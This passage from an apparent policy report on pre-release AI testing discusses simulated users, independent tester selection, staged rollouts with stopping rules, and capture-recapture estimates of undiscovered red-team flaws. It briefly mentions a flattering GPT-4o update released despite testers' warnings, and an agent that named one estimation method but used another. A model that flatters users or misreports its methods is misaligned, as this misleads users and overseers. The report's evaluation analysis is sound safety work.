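Developers can also test difficult conversations without recruiting anyone. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used hard cases drawn from real use to check its protections for under-18s in six areas, including eating disorders and emotional reliance. OpenAI warned that the results do not show how often such problems occur in typical use. The tests also cannot show whether a 13-year-old would follow the model's advice to talk to a parent.

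### Simulated users

Another substitute is to have an AI model play the user. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works with a shopping assistant that ran on GPT-4o. They compared the assistant's success at tasks such as returning an order when the customers were people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria with its success when a model played the customer.

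On the hardest tasks, the assistant failed every time with simulated customers but succeeded 31% of the time with Americans. On easier tasks, it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers but only 39% with Americans. Part of the first gap may be luck. The researchers chose the hardest tasks because the assistant had failed them five times out of five, which would happen about a third of the time on a task with a 20% success rate. Luck explains the second gap less easily, although there were only three tasks at each level of difficulty.

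These errors nearly cancelled out. Across all the chosen tasks, the assistant's average success rate was 50% with simulated customers and 45% with Americans, so a developer looking only at the average would have thought the simulation quite good.

Simulated customers were also more polite than real ones and asked more questions. They matched speakers of African American Vernacular English less well than speakers of Standard American English, with typical gaps between simulated and real success rates of 20 and 12 percentage points respectively. The assistant also succeeded less often with the first group, 39% of the time compared with 51%. Among younger adults, the simulation matched Indian participants about as badly as it matched speakers of African American Vernacular English. These mismatches are a serious drawback if a developer wants simulated users to replace people its program has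 failed to recruit.

*MirrorBench* (2026), however, describes an earlier project, SimulatorArena, in which simulated users ranked AI assistants much as people did, though only for maths tutoring and writing documents. A simulation can therefore rank two models correctly even if its estimates of their success rates are wrong. But neither project involved people in distress, whose behaviour is probably harder to imitate than a shopper's. Simulated users can help in the search for flaws, because even an unrealistic conversation can reveal a real weakness, but they shouldn't fill a quota in the group used to estimate how often flaws occur.

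### An independent selection board

Even a careful developer has a motive to choose testers who will make its product look good. Bommasani and colleagues proposed that a neutral "staged release board", or government auditors, should decide who gets early access. The board would give access to auditors and users from many disciplines and parts of society. It would also protect developers from accusations of favouritism and reassure testers that they would not lose access for reporting something unflattering.

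This last benefit may matter most, since developers currently decide whom to invite back. If the board also had to approve any removal, testers could be blunter with less risk of losing access.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) similarly proposes that trusted outside organisations review researchers before they get access, and that researchers be able to appeal account suspensions. It cites a precedent in social media, where the University of Michigan acted as an intermediary for researchers studying Meta's user data.

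A board would take time to approve testers, and developers now release models every few weeks. The board could save some of that time by approving a standing pool of testers in advance. Models with dangerous abilities would be harder to handle, because the board might need confidential information about a model before deciding who could safely use it.

Independent selection also doesn't guarantee variety. The US government had a say in who joined the GPT-5.6 preview, and the participants were about 20 companies. A board that chose only from applicants would miss the same people that developers miss. It would need a duty to fill quotas and a budget for finding people who don't apply. A sensible first trial would give a board control of half the places in one program and compare what the two groups of testers report.

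### Widening access in stages

A developer's first 300 testers will probably miss a problem that affects one user in 10,000, however well they are chosen. If each stage admits ten times as many people as the one before, such a problem is likely to appear while relatively few people are exposed to it. The last column of the table assumes that people recognise and report one case in ten.

| Users admitted so far | Expected number affected | Chance that at least one is affected | Chance of at least one report |
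|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.03 | 3% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 26% | 3% |
| 30,000 | 3 | 95% | 26% |
| 300,000 | 30 | Almost 100% | 95% |

A developer that stopped at 300,000 users would have exposed about 30 people to the problem, while releasing the model straight to ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would have exposed about 120,000. But poor reporting delays discovery by a stage, so making faults easier to report can help as much as admitting ten times as many people.

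Each stage also has to last long enough for slow problems, such as emotional dependence, to appear. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages, but The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported that paying users would get it within days of the first organisations. That leaves little time for such problems to appear. Longer stages cost the developer revenue and may send impatient customers to a competitor.

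The developer should decide in advance what would make it stop a release. Kembery and Reed recommend that companies commit beforehand to conditions for widening or withdrawing access, and name who is accountable for the decision. Once a launch date is public and the benchmark scores look good, a developer can easily find reasons to dismiss a complaint. OpenAI's leaders did much the same when they released the flattering GPT-4o update after some testers had said the model felt off.

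A stopping rule has to allow for users who don't report faults. Suppose a developer will pause if it receives two reports of the same fault among the first 30,000 users. If the fault affects one user in 10,000 and everyone affected reports it, there is an 80% chance of a pause. If only one in ten of them reports it, the chance falls to about 4%. For severe faults, a single credible report should therefore be enough to delay the next stage while someone investigates. This would cause some false alarms, and a rival or a prankster could cause others, but a delay of a few days is usually tolerable.

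Stopping rules work much less well for harms that also have other causes. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 21 people in a random 30,000. If a new model caused three more cases, nobody could distinguish them from ordinary variation. Even an A/B test would need more than a million people with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Waiting for statistical proof of such a harm would expose a great many people to it, so clinicians would need to read the conversations and judge whether the model made things worse.

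Comparing one stage with the next can also mislead without random assignment. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and its successor. Changes to the model's standing instructions may explain some of this. A developer could keep a randomly chosen group on the old model at every stage, so that a busy exam season or a change to the app would affect both groups.

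### Estimating how many flaws remain

Finding 58 flaws in a model is alarming, and more so if it has 600 in total rather than 60. *Capture–recapture*, a method biologists use to count animals, can give a rough estimate of the total. A biologist catches some fish, marks them and puts them back. If 30% of a second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about 30% of all the fish in the lake.

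Two red teams can do the same with flaws, provided they work separately. Suppose team A finds 40 flaws, team B finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. Team B found 12 of team A's 40, or 30%. If it was equally good at finding the rest, its 30 flaws are 30% of the total:

Estimated total = (40 × 30) / 12 = 100

Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different flaws, which leaves an estimated 42 that neither has found. Even if the teams are perfectly independent, the total number of flaws could plausibly be anywhere from about 65 to 130.

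Real teams are rarely independent, because people with similar training try similar things. Suppose the model has 100 flaws, half of them easy to find. Team A finds 36 of the easy ones and 4 of the hard ones, and team B finds 27 and 3. On average they will have about 20 flaws in common, nearly all of them easy. The formula then gives a total of 60, which would leave only 10 flaws to find, when there are actually 50. The developer would be wrongly reassured because both teams had missed many of the same flaws.

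The estimate can also be far too high if one team tests images and the other tests text, because their findings may have almost nothing in common. It is probably best to give both teams the same broad task but recruit them from different professions or countries. A low estimate still shouldn't reassure anyone, but a high one from teams with the same task is a good reason to keep looking.

Software engineers have used capture–recapture since the early 1990s to estimate how many faults remain after several people have inspected a design or program. Their estimates have often been too low, as one would expect when inspectors notice the same faults. No developer seems to have published such an estimate for a frontier model. In *Apodex Discovery* (2026), the method appears in a task where AI agents had to estimate how many different documents a set of sources contained. In one attempt, the agent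 named capture–recapture but instead scaled up from a small sample, without using the data it had downloaded to match documents.

Matching is harder for a model's flaws than for documents or fish. If one team gets help with a phishing email in Spanish and another gets it in Portuguese, someone has to decide whether they found one flaw or two. In the example above, counting 15 matches instead of 12 would lower the estimate from 100 to 80, and counting 8 would raise it to 150. A developer should set its matching rules before it sees the lists. It should also make a separate estimate for severe flaws, because missing 42 routes to a weapon would be much worse than missing 42 awkward phrases.

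Teams that are kept apart duplicate work and can't build on each other's discoveries. They could work separately for the first week and then share everything. OpenAI had four private companies attack GPT-5.6, so it may already have the lists it would need for a first attempt.

### A record of what testers knew

Outsiders could judge whether early testing was getting better only if a developer also published two documents. The first, published before launch, would describe what its testers could not have seen, for example because none of them was under 18, used the model for more than three weeks or spoke Swahili. The second, published six months after launch, would list the significant problems that had emerged, whether any tester had reported each one, and what the company did about it.

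The second document would distinguish problems nobody found from warnings nobody acted on. It should also include warnings that proved unfounded, so that OpenAI could judge how seriously to take the next tester who says a model feels off.

No developer appears to publish such a record, although OpenAI publishes parts of one. Its card for Astra includes a dated change log and a note, added six days after launch, that observing no failures does not establish reliability. Its GPT-5.5 card includes checkable forecasts, such as an estimate that about 0.056% of conversation turns would potentially violate OpenAI's harassment policy if no other safeguards intervened. OpenAI acknowledges in the card that some of these estimates have significant biases.

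The study by Williams and colleagues comes closest to a full comparison. They fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at GPT-5.4's real rates. They also wrote down three hypotheses in advance and reported that the data did not support one of them. A record should encourage this kind of candour. But the forecasts relied on a change the researchers made to their method after GPT-5.4's release, and the study tracks rates of misbehaviour, not testers' warnings.

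Outsiders can make rougher forecasts using WildChat, the public collection of conversations. OpenAI found that 95% of predictions based on it fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. These forecasts are too imprecise to compare two similar models, but they could show that a supposedly rare problem was common.

Neither the EU's code of practice nor California's SB 53 yet requires developers to publish a comparison of later problems with what their early testers had reported. The EU code asks developers who sign it to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model's risks and to keep monitoring the model after release. It also asks them to analyse the causes of serious incidents, which might reveal an ignored warning, though only to regulators. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk for new frontier models, including the extent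 to which outside evaluators took part.

Bommasani and colleagues suggested a more open approach, modelled on the public bug lists that many software projects keep. Anyone could see which problems people had reported and which ones the developer had not acted on. A public list of jailbreaks would also give attackers things to try, so the developer would have to withhold some entries until it had fixed them.

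Companies are likely to worry more about lawsuits, since a record that a tester predicted an injury would be strong evidence against them. If publication were compulsory, some might discourage testers from putting their concerns in writing, which would make the programs worse. Testers could instead send each report to the developer and an independent body at the same time. That body could first publish totals, such as how many of the year's ten worst problems had appeared in a tester's report, and release the details once the developer had fixed the problems.
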